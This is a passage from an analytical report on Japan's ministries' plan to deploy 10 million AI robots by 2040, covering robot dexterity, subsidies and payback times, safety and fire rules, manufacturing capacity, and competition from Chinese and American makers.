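| Fiscal 2030 | Commercial launch of the GENIAC humanoid |
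| March 2031 | Noetra model that also handles physical space and the properties of objects |

Noetra's most useful model for robots is due at the end of fiscal 2030, too late to help meet the target of installing 347,000 robots by 2030. Those robots will have to run on AIRoA's model, foreign models or software that individual makers develop. Noetra's work could matter much more for the millions of robots planned for the 2030s.

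### What the ministries think robots can do

The roadmaps contain a fairly sober account of the technology as it stood in May 2026.

| Ability | Where it works | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on wheels | Level, orderly places such as factories | Planning a route outdoors or through clutter |
| Walking on legs | Early use only | Planning a route and walking stably, even in simple places |
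| Grasping and moving things | Simple jobs, mostly gripping and letting go | Speed and quality |
| Fine hand work | Costly systems programmed for one task | AI robots for one task or for many |

A mobile robot may stop when its surroundings change and it can no longer determine its position. It may also misjudge whether a gap is wide enough and keep taking detours, or it may fall over. Users therefore spend a lot of time on preparation, and workers occasionally have to step in, so the ministries conclude that mobile robots are not yet practical enough for complex workplaces.

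AI robots have the most trouble with hand work that allows no mistakes, such as handling a circuit board that could crack. They mostly use their fingertips for tasks they can retry, such as folding a towel. The ministries rate multi-purpose fine hand work, which would need a hand with several fingers, as "difficult at present" (現時点では困難), and they rate AI robots that do only one kind of fine hand work the same way.

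### Newer results and what they mean for a workplace

Some results from abroad are more encouraging. In November 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a VLA that it had improved with reinforcement learning on real robots. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

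In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a video of a humanoid walking around a kitchen as it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, which took about four minutes without human help. The task requires more than gripping and letting go. But viewers can't tell from a successful video how many attempts failed. Results also vary greatly between machines. In September 2026 the Japanese care robot's arm shook when it tried to pour a drink.

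In June 2025, Figure reported that its humanoid took about four seconds per package in warehouse work, which the company described as close to human speed, and turned the barcode the right way about 95 percent of the time. At that rate, it would handle about 900 packages an hour and leave about 45 with the barcode facing the wrong way. These results are more than a year old, and the best robots are probably better now.

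Whether a robot saves labor can depend on how much time people spend dealing with its failures. Suppose a robot places 60 items an hour on shelves, a job that would take a person 15 minutes. If 5 percent of attempts fail and a worker needs five minutes to sort out each failure, the failures also take 15 minutes, so the shop saves no labor. At a 1 percent failure rate, the average time between interventions rises from 20 minutes to 100, and the worker spends only three minutes an hour on failures, which saves the shop 12 minutes of labor.

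Long tasks require even more reliable robots. If a job has ten steps and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, each step must succeed almost 99 percent of the time for the whole job to succeed 90 percent of the time. Being able to notice an error and try again can therefore help more than a slightly better grip.

The GENIAC humanoid project's published goals are success rates of 75 percent on one measure and 60 percent on another in August 2027, rising to 90 and 75 percent in September 2029. Its developers want to begin with logistics and move on to precise manufacturing work. Even if they meet the 2029 goals, the robot will still fail one attempt in ten on the better measure about a year before it goes on sale. That might be acceptable for moving cartons, where the robot can try again, but hardly for assembling expensive parts.

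### How long dexterity could take

Optimists expect robots to follow the path of language models, which improved quickly once developers had enough data and computing power. They can cite RT-2 as evidence that internet data helps robots handle unfamiliar objects, and π*0.6 as evidence that practice makes robots more reliable. Developers can also copy a skill to every compatible robot overnight, without teaching each one separately as they would human trainees. If a few thousand robots become useful enough to justify their cost, their data could speed up later development.

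Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that this will work for hands. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that people rely on a rich sense of touch and that developers have no comparable record of touch. A camera cannot capture what someone feels when reaching for a coin in a pocket, so on this view more video will not produce a dexterous robot, however large the model. Brooks also warns that a full-size walking robot can seriously injure someone when it falls, which is another reason to expect robots in shops and care homes to have wheels.

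Developers could answer Brooks by adding touch sensors, and the GENIAC humanoid team plans to train its model on force measurements. The disagreement is then about how much touch a robot needs. A camera and a simple force sensor in the wrist may be enough to put bottles on a shelf, but are much less likely to be enough for threading a cable through a machine or washing a frail person. Good touch sensors must also survive years of knocks and dirt, and developers would have to collect touch data almost from scratch.

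Goldberg takes a position between these two. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they can collect the data for more capable models later. The Japanese ministries propose something similar, starting with patrols and carrying. This approach depends on the first robots being good enough for customers to keep, but it does not require a sudden breakthrough.

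Another reason for caution is that rare failures take a long time to remove. Researchers had self-driving vehicles on public roads by the 1990s, but driverless taxis only began to spread in the 2020s. Warehouse robots have an easier job than robots that lift patients because they can usually stop safely and call for help, while a robot cannot stop halfway through lifting someone.

The doubts about dexterity are therefore more serious for 2030 than for 2040. Much of the work planned for this decade does not require fine hand work, and the remaining obstacles are mostly speed, setup and supervision. Robots could master fine hand work five years later than the ministries expect and still leave some time before 2040. But the delay would fall in the years when Japan has to install most of its robots, and it would affect small factories and care homes most, because so much of their work is done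 by hand.

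## Subsidies, public purchasing and safety rules

Even a robot that stocks shelves well won't sell if it costs too much. Makers won't invest in mass production without enough demand, while buyers are waiting for mass production to lower the price. In the AI Robotics Strategy, the conference of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) calls this a vicious circle and promises to support supply and demand at the same time.

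The deadlock comes largely from fixed costs. Suppose a maker spends 10 billion yen designing a robot and equipping a factory. To recover that money, it has to charge 10 million yen per robot on top of parts and labor if it sells 1,000 robots, but only 100,000 yen if it sells 100,000. The maker could charge the lower price from the start, but it would lose most of its investment if large orders didn't come.

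Buyers also have a reason to wait because robots are improving quickly. A machine that a shop buys in 2027 may look outdated by 2029, so waiting can make sense even when the current robot would pay for itself.

### One shop's payback time

If a supermarket spends eight hours of staff time a day restocking drinks and cleaning floors, 350 days a year, the work costs 4.2 million yen a year at an assumed labor cost of 1,500 yen an hour. A robot costs 3 million yen plus 1 million for setup, and yearly upkeep is 10 percent of the purchase price. If the robot takes over 30 percent of the work, the shop saves 1.26 million yen a year in labor, or 960,000 yen after upkeep, and recovers its 4 million yen in a little over four years.

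The table shows how payback time changes with the price and the share of the work the robot does. Setup costs 1 million yen in every case.

| Price of the robot | 15 percent of the work | 30 percent of the work | 60 percent of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million yen | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 million yen | 12 years | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 million yen | Never | 42 years | 7.2 years |

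Assuming a seven-year life, the 3-million-yen robot is a reasonable purchase if it does 30 percent of the work, but a bad one if it does 15 percent. The 10-million-yen model does not quite pay for itself even if it does 60 percent.

A subsidy of half the purchase price would shorten the payback on the 3-million-yen robot from 4.2 years to 2.6 if it does 30 percent of the work. The 10-million-yen robot would still take 23 years to pay back, because upkeep offsets most of the savings. Subsidies can bring forward purchases that are already nearly worthwhile, but they do little for a robot that is too expensive to run.

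The savings in the table are also less certain than they appear. A robot that saves 2.4 hours a day in short stretches lowers the wage bill only if the manager can shorten a shift or give staff other useful work. But a shop that cannot find workers may value the robot by the sales it would otherwise lose, and a warehouse with two shifts can use the robot for twice as many hours.

### Subsidies for trials and repeat orders

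The ministries plan different support for trials and full deployment. During trials, subsidies would help users buy their first machines and help developers collect data.

The ministries will give priority to promising early projects, in which makers work with what the ministries call "teaching customers". These customers help from development through full deployment, explaining which functions matter and how experienced staff do the job. The robot could end up suiting only that customer, so the ministries want makers to turn the results into parts and software that others can use too.

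For full deployment, the ministries want large buyers to commit to repeat orders. A retail chain that promised to buy 2,000 robots a year for five years would give the maker a reason to build a factory and evidence of demand to show its bank. But the chain could be left with obsolete robots, or with nobody to repair them if the maker goes bankrupt.

The ministries promise to reduce this risk for buyers but haven't explained how. They could cover part of the loss if robots miss an agreed level of performance, guarantee a resale price or support leasing. Any of these would move some of the cost of failure to taxpayers, so buyers would still need to bear enough of the risk to choose carefully. In July 2026 the government was still considering what form the support should take, according to the Cabinet Office's draft investment plan, *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026).

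Existing subsidies don't fit this approach well. In retail, they exclude the large chains that could place such orders. Security companies usually pay for robots by the month, but government subsidies mostly cover upfront costs, as METI told a regulatory reform working group in April. The ministries intend to consider supporting monthly services too.

That change could help a lot, because users on monthly contracts don't get stuck with an old machine. But the supplier then has to finance the robots. A start-up that rents out 1,000 robots costing 3 million yen each needs 3 billion yen before it has collected much rent. The ministries promise to improve financing for start-ups at every stage of growth, which may matter as much here as the subsidies.

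### Government as a steady customer

The ministries also want public bodies to place steady orders for robots for disaster response, construction, defense and research. A government that commits to purchases several years ahead gives robot makers more certainty than a private company, which may drop its robot plans in a bad year.

Fire departments would test robots, and the government would then run model projects and equip them with the machines that proved safe and useful. The defense ministry plans to greatly expand research and to have troops try out robots before it considers larger orders.

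Steady public orders could still be small. Buying 100,000 robots at 3 million yen each would cost public bodies 300 billion yen and meet 1 percent of the target. Buying robots that climb over rubble would also do little to lower the price of robots that restock drinks. But the two types may share motors, gears and sensors, so public orders could help component makers more than robot makers.

### Standards, integrators and a test center

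Much of the expense of a robot comes after the purchase, when an integrator connects it to the building and to other machines. With a common interface, an elevator maker, for example, would develop the connection once for all compatible robots.

The ministries want shared standards for modules such as grippers, for data formats and for safety arguments, in which a maker sets out the evidence that a robot is safe for a particular use. They are also promoting open software for factories, such as ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for connecting the parts of a robot. Japanese makers could lose sales under open standards because a cheaper foreign gripper could fit the same robot, though users would welcome the competition.

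Someone still has to adapt the robot to the workplace, but few firms know both AI and robotics. The ministries want existing integrators to learn AI and AI companies to learn how to install robots. They are also building a network of advisers for small manufacturers, together with regional support centers, and plan to extend the network to other industries.

A shortage of trained installers could limit the effect of the subsidies. If the government pays for more robots before there are enough people to install them, integrators can raise their fees, and part of the subsidy will cover those higher fees instead of additional robots.

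The national test and development center, which the ministries call a Center of Excellence, would bring these efforts together. It would have full-size copies of factories, warehouses and disaster sites, and computers for storing data and training models. Robot makers, integrators and large customers would run robots there, measure their safety and reliability, and train staff.

A small warehouse operator cannot afford to test robots for months, but it could rely on results from a test center's replica of a similar warehouse. This works only if the center publishes results that buyers can compare, including failures. The strategy gives no location, budget or opening date for the center.

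### The public money so far

The largest official figure for spending on physical AI is 10.5 trillion yen through fiscal 2040, in the Cabinet Office's July plan. The plan does not break the total down into government and company spending. The total covers research, factories, components, AI models, public purchases and companies' spending on robots, but not data centers, which are listed separately.

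The 10.5 trillion yen is closer to a forecast than a budget. Officials arrived at such figures mainly by asking large companies about their investment plans and adding up the answers. Where companies had no clear plans, as is likely for the 2030s, officials extrapolated from market trends. They used standard assumptions for the public share and expect to revise the figures.

The same plan puts the wider economic effects at 144.4 trillion yen. That figure includes robot makers' additional output, orders for their suppliers, and spending that results from higher incomes. It is not a return on the 10.5 trillion yen, and it overlaps with the effects in other fields.

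Annual budgets are firmer but do not separate robots from chips and AI. METI's draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside 1.239 trillion yen for AI and semiconductors, almost four times the 332.8 billion yen set aside the year before. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 brought the total to about 1.5 trillion yen, according to a budget examiner's summary. The money supports next-generation chips and AI models for robots, and Noetra's project alone has a budget of 387.3 billion yen.

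METI has requested 7.8 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, including 2 trillion for AI, semiconductors and robots, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). Part of the increase reflects a change in how the government budgets. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to end the reliance on supplementary budgets, so the request includes spending that METI would usually have sought later, Jiji Press reported in *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*.

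It is fairer to compare the 2 trillion yen with the 1.5 trillion yen, which gives an increase of about a third, although the two categories may not match exactly. The larger figure is also only a request, and the cabinet normally settles the draft budget in late December.

The new budget process could help break the deadlock. A subsidy that appears in one supplementary budget and may be gone the next year is of little use to a maker planning a factory. Regular funding would be easier to plan around, especially if parliament also authorized purchases over several years.

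### What 10 million robots would cost

The total bill depends mostly on the price per robot.

| Price per robot | Cost of 10 million | Average per year, fiscal 2027 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million yen | 10 trillion yen | 0.7 trillion yen |
| 3 million yen | 30 trillion yen | 2.1 trillion yen |
| 10 million yen | 100 trillion yen | 7.1 trillion yen |

These sums leave out setup, upkeep and replacements. If yearly upkeep cost 10 percent of the purchase price, 10 million robots at 3 million yen each would add 3 trillion yen a year.

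All three prices are realistic for some kind of robot. In 2025 the Chinese maker Unitree advertised its small R1 humanoid from $5,900, the G1 from $16,000 and the full-size H1 for about $90,000. At 160 yen to the dollar, these come to roughly 0.9 million, 2.6 million and 14 million yen. Prices have probably fallen since, but a list price can exclude hardware that a buyer needs. The basic G1, for instance, comes without working fingers, so it would need extra hardware to stock a shelf.

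The 10.5 trillion yen plan is hard to reconcile with the target of 10 million robots. It would cover that many only if each cost about 1 million yen and nothing was left for research or factories. Noetra alone would take almost a tenth of the plan if it received the full 1 trillion yen of public money that The Manila Times (2026) mentions. The ministries may expect very cheap robots or count existing machines with added AI. The plan may also leave out much of what users will spend, such as monthly rental fees.

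The government cannot pay for most of the robots. If each one costs 3 million yen, a 50 percent subsidy would total 15 trillion yen, more than all the public and private funding in the plan. The full price of the robots would average 2.1 trillion yen a year, more than METI's entire 2027 request for AI, semiconductors and robots.

Japanese companies together could afford the robots more easily. The average cost of 2.1 trillion yen a year is about 1 percent of the 200 trillion yen they would invest in fiscal 2040 under METI's main scenario. But if purchases grow by 40 percent a year after 2030, companies would have to buy almost 3 million robots in 2040 alone, for about 8.6 trillion yen. They would spend that much only if the robots paid for themselves, so public money can help start the market but is not enough to bring it to 10 million robots.

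### Fences, batteries and fire doors

Safety rules can keep employers from using robots where they need them, even if the robots become cheaper. Japanese rules require a fence or similar barrier around an industrial robot that could endanger workers, unless its motors have a rated output of 80 watts or less. All 16 roadmaps from the conference of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) except the one for defense list this rule as a problem.

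An 80-watt motor is weak for a machine that moves goods. Even without losses, it can lift only about 16 kilograms at half a meter per second, and an arm has to lift its own weight too. Stronger robots need more power, but fencing in a robot meant to drive through a shop would defeat the robot's purpose.

The rule allows work beside a stronger robot in some cases. Since 2013 the labor ministry has let employers omit the fence if they assess the risks and find that the robot does not endanger workers. This assessment is manageable for an arm that repeats one movement but much harder for an AI robot that generates new movements and drives to places the employer did not consider.

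A panel of experts is working out which safety duties, skills and technical standards should apply to machines that operate autonomously or by remote control. The ministries will use its findings to consider rules for individual types of machine, including AI robots, but have set no deadline. The land ministry adopted safety rules for automated construction machines in March 2025 and now plans to refine them through trials.

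Fire rules affect how many hours a day a robot can work. Factories and warehouses want several robots to recharge themselves at night, but the robots' lithium-ion batteries can catch fire when nobody is there. The ministries plan to collect cases and clarify how the Fire Service Act and local fire ordinances apply. If staff had to be present during charging, a robot would lose much of its advantage on the night shift.

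Building rules require large warehouses to be divided into sections by fire walls and shutters, and a robot that stops in a doorway could keep a shutter from closing. The ministries want standard designs in which robots stay clear of these openings when a fire detector goes off. This seems to be one of the easier problems to solve, since the robot only needs a reliable signal from the building and a safe place to go.

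### Public roads

A security robot that patrols a street or public plaza must follow the Road Traffic Act. It may count as a "remotely operated small vehicle", a category Japan created in 2023 for slow robots on sidewalks. If it does, the law requires a person to operate it remotely, so the robot saves less labor.

Makers may also have to meet a Japanese industrial standard, JIS B 8445, whose safety requirements overlap with those for remotely operated vehicles. METI warned that certification could raise the price of each robot, and that makers might have to repeat it with every new version. Repeated certification could be a serious obstacle for AI robots because developers want to update them frequently, and slow approval would leave users with older software, including its known faults.

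Updates still need some checking, but regulators could require a full review only for those that affect speed, force or the safety system and accept standard tests for the rest. The ministries promise to avoid excessive double regulation but have not proposed a specific solution. They also plan rules for four-legged robots that walk along public roads between a building site and the site office.

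### Privacy and accidents

Hotel delivery robots need cameras to navigate, and these may record guests' faces or the inside of their rooms. Hotels have no clear rules for handling this data. The ministries plan to clarify who is responsible for the data, whom guests should contact after a leak and how compensation should work.

Privacy rules will also affect how quickly robots improve, because developers want to train their models on the same recordings. A picture of a hotel room can reveal a lot about a guest even with faces removed.

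Responsibility for accidents is as unclear in hotels as in care homes. Japan's Product Liability Act covers defects in physical products, including robots with built-in software, but not software on its own. The Act is therefore harder to apply to faults that arise after delivery through an update or new training data.

The shipbuilding roadmap proposes recording AI decisions and sensor readings so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. It also calls for dividing responsibility more clearly among makers, integrators and users. Good records would help insurers set prices, and a small hotel might accept the remaining risk if insurance against it were cheap.

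The ministries hope a safety certification system will reassure buyers. They may also extend JC-STAR, an existing security label for internet-connected products, to cover robots. To encourage makers to take part, they plan to link subsidies to certification, for example by making it a condition of support.

In July the Cabinet Office still listed certification and safety rules as matters to examine, with no completion date. If the government requires certification for the robots it pays for before the system is ready, it will delay the first large orders. If it pays for uncertified robots in the meantime, some early buyers may end up with machines that do not meet the later standard.

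## Whether industry can supply 10 million robots

Japan had 450,500 industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to The Robot Report, citing data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The target of 10 million AI robots is 22 times that number. It is also twice the number of industrial robots in factories worldwide, which reached 5 million in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

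The comparison with industrial robots is a little unfair, because many of the planned robots would be carts and floor cleaners, which are simpler than factory arms. But the ministries have not published a count of the AI robots already in use in Japan, so industrial robot figures are the best starting point.

### What Japan buys and what it makes

Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots in 2025, 19 percent fewer than the year before, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market after China. IFR expects slight growth in Japan but no major recovery in the short to medium term.

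Many of these purchases only replace old machines. In 2024, factories installed 44,500 robots, but the number in operation rose by only 3 percent, or about 13,000. The other 31,000 or so offset robots that had gone out of use.

Japan's robot makers are doing much better than their home market. They produced 207,004 robots in 2025, up 17.5 percent, with a value of 945 billion yen, according to the Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications*. The association's percentages imply that makers shipped about 38,000 robots within Japan and exported about 173,000. Domestic shipments of arc-welding robots fell 35 percent, while exports rose 22 percent. In its annual report, *2025年度事業報告書* (2026), the association expects orders to grow again in 2026 as investment in AI revives demand from chip and electronics makers.

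Japan's robot industry has factories, suppliers and customers, but it exports more than four in five of the robots it makes. Japan could in principle keep more of them, but robots built for factories, such as welding arms for car plants, are of little use in workplaces like supermarkets.

Service robots are closer to what the ministries want. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024, according to the IFR release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Almost half of them, 117,500, were for transport and logistics. The true total is higher because the IFR counted only the sales of 238 suppliers, not the whole industry.

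Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household use, so industry can build small, cheap robots by the tens of millions. But a robot vacuum has only a few motors and doesn't have to pick up objects. The difficulty of supplying 10 million AI robots therefore depends heavily on how many of them need arms.

### Forty percent a year

The 2030 targets in the roadmaps from the conference of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) add up to 347,000 robots. To reach 10 million by 2040, the number of robots would have to grow 28.8-fold in ten years, or about 40 percent a year.

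At that pace, Japan would have fewer than 2 million robots in 2035 and would add nearly 2.9 million in 2040 alone. It would also have to replace robots that wear out. The table shows how many robots industry would need to deliver if each lasts exactly five or ten years, assuming that deliveries before 2030 grew at the same rate.

| Year | Robots in use | Net additions | Deliveries with a five-year life | Deliveries with a ten-year life |
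|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.49 million | 0.14 million | 0.17 million | 0.14 million |
| 2035 | 1.9 million | 0.53 million | 0.65 million | 0.55 million |
| 2040 | 10 million | 2.9 million | 3.5 million | 3.0 million |

Replacements add little while the fleet is growing this fast, but they matter much more after 2040. Keeping 10 million robots at work takes 2 million new ones a year if each lasts five years, or 1 million if each lasts ten.

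Factories built to meet peak demand could soon have too little work. If the fleet stopped growing at 10 million and each robot lasted five years, deliveries would fall from 3.5 million in 2040 to about 900,000 in 2041, when only the robots delivered in 2036 would need replacing. Makers would need large exports or a growing home market to keep the factories fully used.

If yearly additions rose by the same number each year, the peak would be about 1.8 million robots a year instead of 2.9 million. But Japan would then need about 3 million robots by 2035, over a million more than on the 40 percent path, and many of them would have to do fine hand work, which the ministries expect robots to manage only from about 2030.

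The starting point of 347,000 is also too low, because 12 of the 18 fields have no figure for 2030. If those fields brought the 2030 total to 500,000, the required growth would fall to 35 percent a year. With a million robots in 2030, it would be 26 percent. In the fields with figures for both years, the plan goes from 347,000 robots in 2030 to 6.15 million in 2040, or 33 percent growth a year. That is probably the fairest measure of how fast the ministries expect robots to spread, and it is still very fast.

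The world market for professional service robots is growing more slowly than Japan's target requires. If sales kept rising by 24 percent a year from 250,000 robots in 2025, they would reach about 6.3 million in 2040, and Japan would need to buy almost half of them.

### Cars did it in the 1960s

Japanese industry has managed such growth before. It built about 165,000 passenger cars in 1960 and about 3.2 million in 1970, an increase of 34 percent a year. Those outputs are close to the net additions in the table, and a car contains far more material than a cart with an arm.

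More recent examples are even faster. Tesla's deliveries grew 55 percent a year, from about 22,000 cars in 2013 to 1.8 million in 2023. Apple sold 11.6 million iPhones in fiscal 2008 and 125 million four years later. Building 3 million robots a year is well within what modern manufacturing can do if the design is settled and customers want the product.

Carmakers in 1960 already knew how to build a working car, and a telephone does not need an engineer to adapt it to each customer's home. Most AI robots do not yet meet either condition. Their makers still have to automate the seeing and deciding that carmakers left to the driver, and many robots need work on site before they are useful.

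A shortage of installers could limit growth more than factory capacity does. If each of the 2.9 million robots added in 2040 took one technician two days to set up, Japan would need about 26,000 full-time technicians. At ten days per robot, it would need about 130,000. Robots that users can set up themselves are therefore almost as important to the target as cheap ones.

### What the 70 percent share means

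Japan held about 70 percent of the industrial robot market in 2024, according to a NEDO survey cited in the government's AI robotics strategy. That market centers on carmaking and semiconductors.

The 70 percent share attributed to Japan probably refers to sales value or to a narrower group of robots, because it cannot be a share of the number of robots. IFR counted 542,076 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. Chinese makers installed about 170,000 of them in China, judging by the growth rates in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is 31 percent of the world total, so Japan could have 70 percent only if Europe, the United States and South Korea had made no robots.

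METI used an earlier NEDO survey to compare market shares in 2022:

| Home of the makers | Industrial robots (0.8 trillion yen) | Service robots, including drones (2.8 trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65.9% | 11.7% |
| United States | 0.5% | 35.5% |
| China | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| Europe | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Other | 2.4% | 4.3% |

Japan dominates the smaller market but is weak in the larger one. Its combined share is about 24 percent, below the 30 percent of multi-purpose robot sales that the ministries want by 2040. The service figures are a rough guide because they include drones, which the strategy leaves out. The world's largest drone maker is Chinese, so China's lead in ground robots may be smaller.

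Even in factory robots, Japan's share has been declining, as METI acknowledged in the same slides. In 2025, Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in their home market, nearly as many as Japan produced in total. But they have not pushed foreign makers out of China, where foreign makers' installations grew by 27 percent that year, compared with 15 percent for Chinese makers.

### Motors, gears and sensors

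The ministries put much of their hope in components. An electric motor works best when it spins fast, but a robot's elbow has to turn slowly and with great force. A set of gears called a reducer converts the first kind of motion into the second. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with almost 100 times the turning force.

One common type, the strain wave gear, fits a large gear ratio into a small space. A slightly flexible ring with 200 teeth sits inside a rigid one with 202. An oval plug presses the flexible ring against the rigid one at two points, and each full turn of the plug shifts the flexible ring by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn.

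The gears in a robot's joints are hard to make well. If they have a sixtieth of a degree of play, the tip of a one-meter arm can be off by about 0.3 millimeters, and the errors of several joints add up. The teeth must also keep their shape through years of starts and stops. Sensors in the joints measure the angle so that the controller can correct the movement. Japanese firms such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco have specialized in making these gears for decades, and Nabtesco says it makes about 60 percent of the world's precision reducers for the joints of medium and large industrial robots.

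Even with this head start, component makers would have to expand greatly. The robots Japan built in 2025 contained at most 1.2 million joints, assuming six each. If half of the 2.9 million robots added in 2040 had a single six-joint arm, they would need 8.6 million joints, each with a motor and a reducer, not counting replacements, wheels or exports. Robots with two arms and legs would need several times as many.

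Components could be Japan's safest business, because a maker of precision reducers can also sell to Chinese and American robot makers. The risk is that AI robots may not need such precise gears. A robot that tracks its hand with a camera can correct small errors, so a cheaper gear may be good enough for putting bottles on a shelf. Unitree already uses simpler planetary gears.

The car industry has made other parts cheaper. METI notes that mass production for electric and self-driving cars has made cameras and laser sensors affordable, and some prices have fallen by about half in four years. The average price of lithium-ion cells fell by 97 percent between the 1990s and 2018. Any robot maker can buy these parts, but those in China, the largest producer of electric cars, are close to most of the suppliers.

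### Why Japanese makers fell behind outside factories

According to the ministries, Japan is weak in service robots because few businesses outside manufacturing bought robots, so makers lacked the steady orders they needed to improve their products and lower their prices. The ministries add that service customers cared less about the precision and endurance that Japanese makers were good at, and wanted affordable robots that worked in their buildings with little preparation.

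Japanese makers traditionally developed a robot's hardware and software together for each use, which suits a welding line that has to run for years without a fault. Service robots increasingly combine standard modules from different companies, as personal computers do. This lowers costs and lets a maker replace a camera or gripper without redesigning the rest of the robot.

METI's expert panel said in October 2025 that Japan had not foreseen how quickly AI would advance or how feasible multi-purpose robots would become. The ministries now want to support specialist designers, contract manufacturers and integrators alongside the traditional robot makers. This seems sensible, although the ministries are asking established firms to help build a market in which their integrated products would be easier to replace.

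By the end of 2022, the Japanese family restaurant group Skylark had put about 3,000 cat-faced serving robots from Pudu, a company in Shenzhen, into its restaurants. Japan did have demand for such robots, but a Chinese company had the right product at the right price.

### Chinese, American and Japanese makers

Sales of humanoids are still small, though they get most of the attention among multi-purpose robots. About 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimeters) were sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate AI training data. Carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant.

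Chinese companies make most humanoid robots. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and its competitor AgiBot announced in December that it had built its 5,000th robot. These figures are consistent with the federation's total because Unitree's popular G1 is only about 1.3 meters tall and many of its buyers are laboratories.

American companies have more money and larger plans but had delivered far fewer humanoids by the end of 2025. Figure designed its first production line to build up to 12,000 robots a year. Elon Musk had hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but it fell well short. In January 2026, Musk said the company would convert a car production line in California to build a million Optimus robots a year.

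Investors' valuations of robot companies do not track the number of robots either. According to METI's slides, Figure was valued at about 5.9 trillion yen, more than 20 times Unitree's roughly 250 billion. Investors may be betting that having the best AI will matter more than early sales, and that a good robot body will be easy to copy.

Some comparisons in METI's slides exaggerate how much foreign companies spend on robots. The slides list Tesla's 2024 spending as $4.5 billion on research and $11.3 billion on capital investment, but these sums also cover its cars. The $500 billion listed for Nvidia is for AI infrastructure in general.

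Still, Japanese robotics companies have raised much less money than foreign ones such as Figure, which raised more than 150 billion yen in September 2025 alone. Mujin, which makes software and systems for warehouse robots, raised 36.4 billion yen in December 2025, bringing its total to 59.6 billion. Telexistence, whose robots restock shelves, had raised a little over 27.5 billion yen.

Prices are harder to compare because the machines differ. The average robot that Japan produced in 2025 was worth about 4.6 million yen. Unitree sells its smallest humanoid for about 0.9 million yen, but that is a different product from a factory arm that places parts within a fraction of a millimeter for ten years. In the United States, the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a household humanoid at $20,000, or about 3.2 million yen.

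Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, rising to 1.2 million by 2030, Reuters reported, which would mean growth of about 90 percent a year. Japan's GENIAC humanoid is not due to go on sale until fiscal 2030. If the forecast is roughly right, foreign makers will by then have sold hundreds of thousands of robots and learned from their faults.

Forecasts like this deserve some suspicion. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs expected shipments of 1.4 million humanoids in 2035, so the two banks forecast almost the same number for dates five years apart. IFR says most humanoid applications remain specialized and often need a person to control the robot. But Chinese makers also build carts, cleaning robots and four-legged machines, which are closer to what most of the early tasks in Japan's plan require.

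China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to direct AI research toward physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Japanese makers will therefore compete with companies that also have state support and whose home market for industrial robots is almost ten times as large as Japan's.

### Filling the gap with imports

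Imports make the target of 10 million much more realistic. If Japanese makers can't produce enough suitable robots in the 2030s, foreign makers probably can, and their robots would count toward the target too. Japanese companies already use Chinese hardware. When GMO AI & Robotics announced new services in Tokyo in September 2026, humanoids from China's Unitree danced at the event.

Unlike shops, hotels and restaurants, Japan's factories have so far bought mostly Japanese robots. Japanese makers ship about as many industrial robots within the country as the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts in new installations there, so few of those installed can be imports.

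But imports would make it harder to reach the strategy's sales goal. The ministries want Japanese firms to sell robots worth 20 trillion yen in 2040, in a world market of 60 trillion. At 3 million yen each, the 2.9 million robots that Japan adds that year would cost about 8.6 trillion yen. If Japanese firms supplied all of them, they would still need to sell 11.4 trillion yen worth abroad, or 22 percent of the foreign market. If they supplied none, they would need 39 percent of the foreign market, where they would face the same competitors that had outsold them in Japan.

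Imported robots also raise a security concern, because they have cameras and microphones inside warehouses and care homes, and their makers may be able to change their software from abroad. The ministries warn against depending too heavily on particular countries or companies. They want Japan to keep core software, components, production and maintenance at home, and METI calls investment in open domestic hardware essential as a precaution against "countries of concern" (懸念国).

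The danger grows with the number of robots. If imports stopped, a fleet with a five-year life would shrink by about a fifth every year, and faster if spare parts ran out. If the supplier switched off a cloud service that the robots needed, they could all stop on the same day. A country that relied on 10 million robots for deliveries and care would have few workers to take over.

Japan could limit the risk without banning foreign robots. A Chinese cart that moves boxes in one warehouse poses little danger if it runs on a closed network and the owner can get parts elsewhere. The police, the military and power stations have good reason to pay more for domestic machines. Buyers could also combine foreign robot hardware with Japanese AI, which would protect their data but not their supply of parts.

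A strict rule favoring Japanese robots would give domestic makers the orders they lack, but if their robots were more expensive or worse than foreign ones, shops and care homes would buy fewer robots. The ministries would then have to choose between the industrial goal and the target of 10 million robots, a choice they have so far avoided.

### Where the 60 trillion yen comes from

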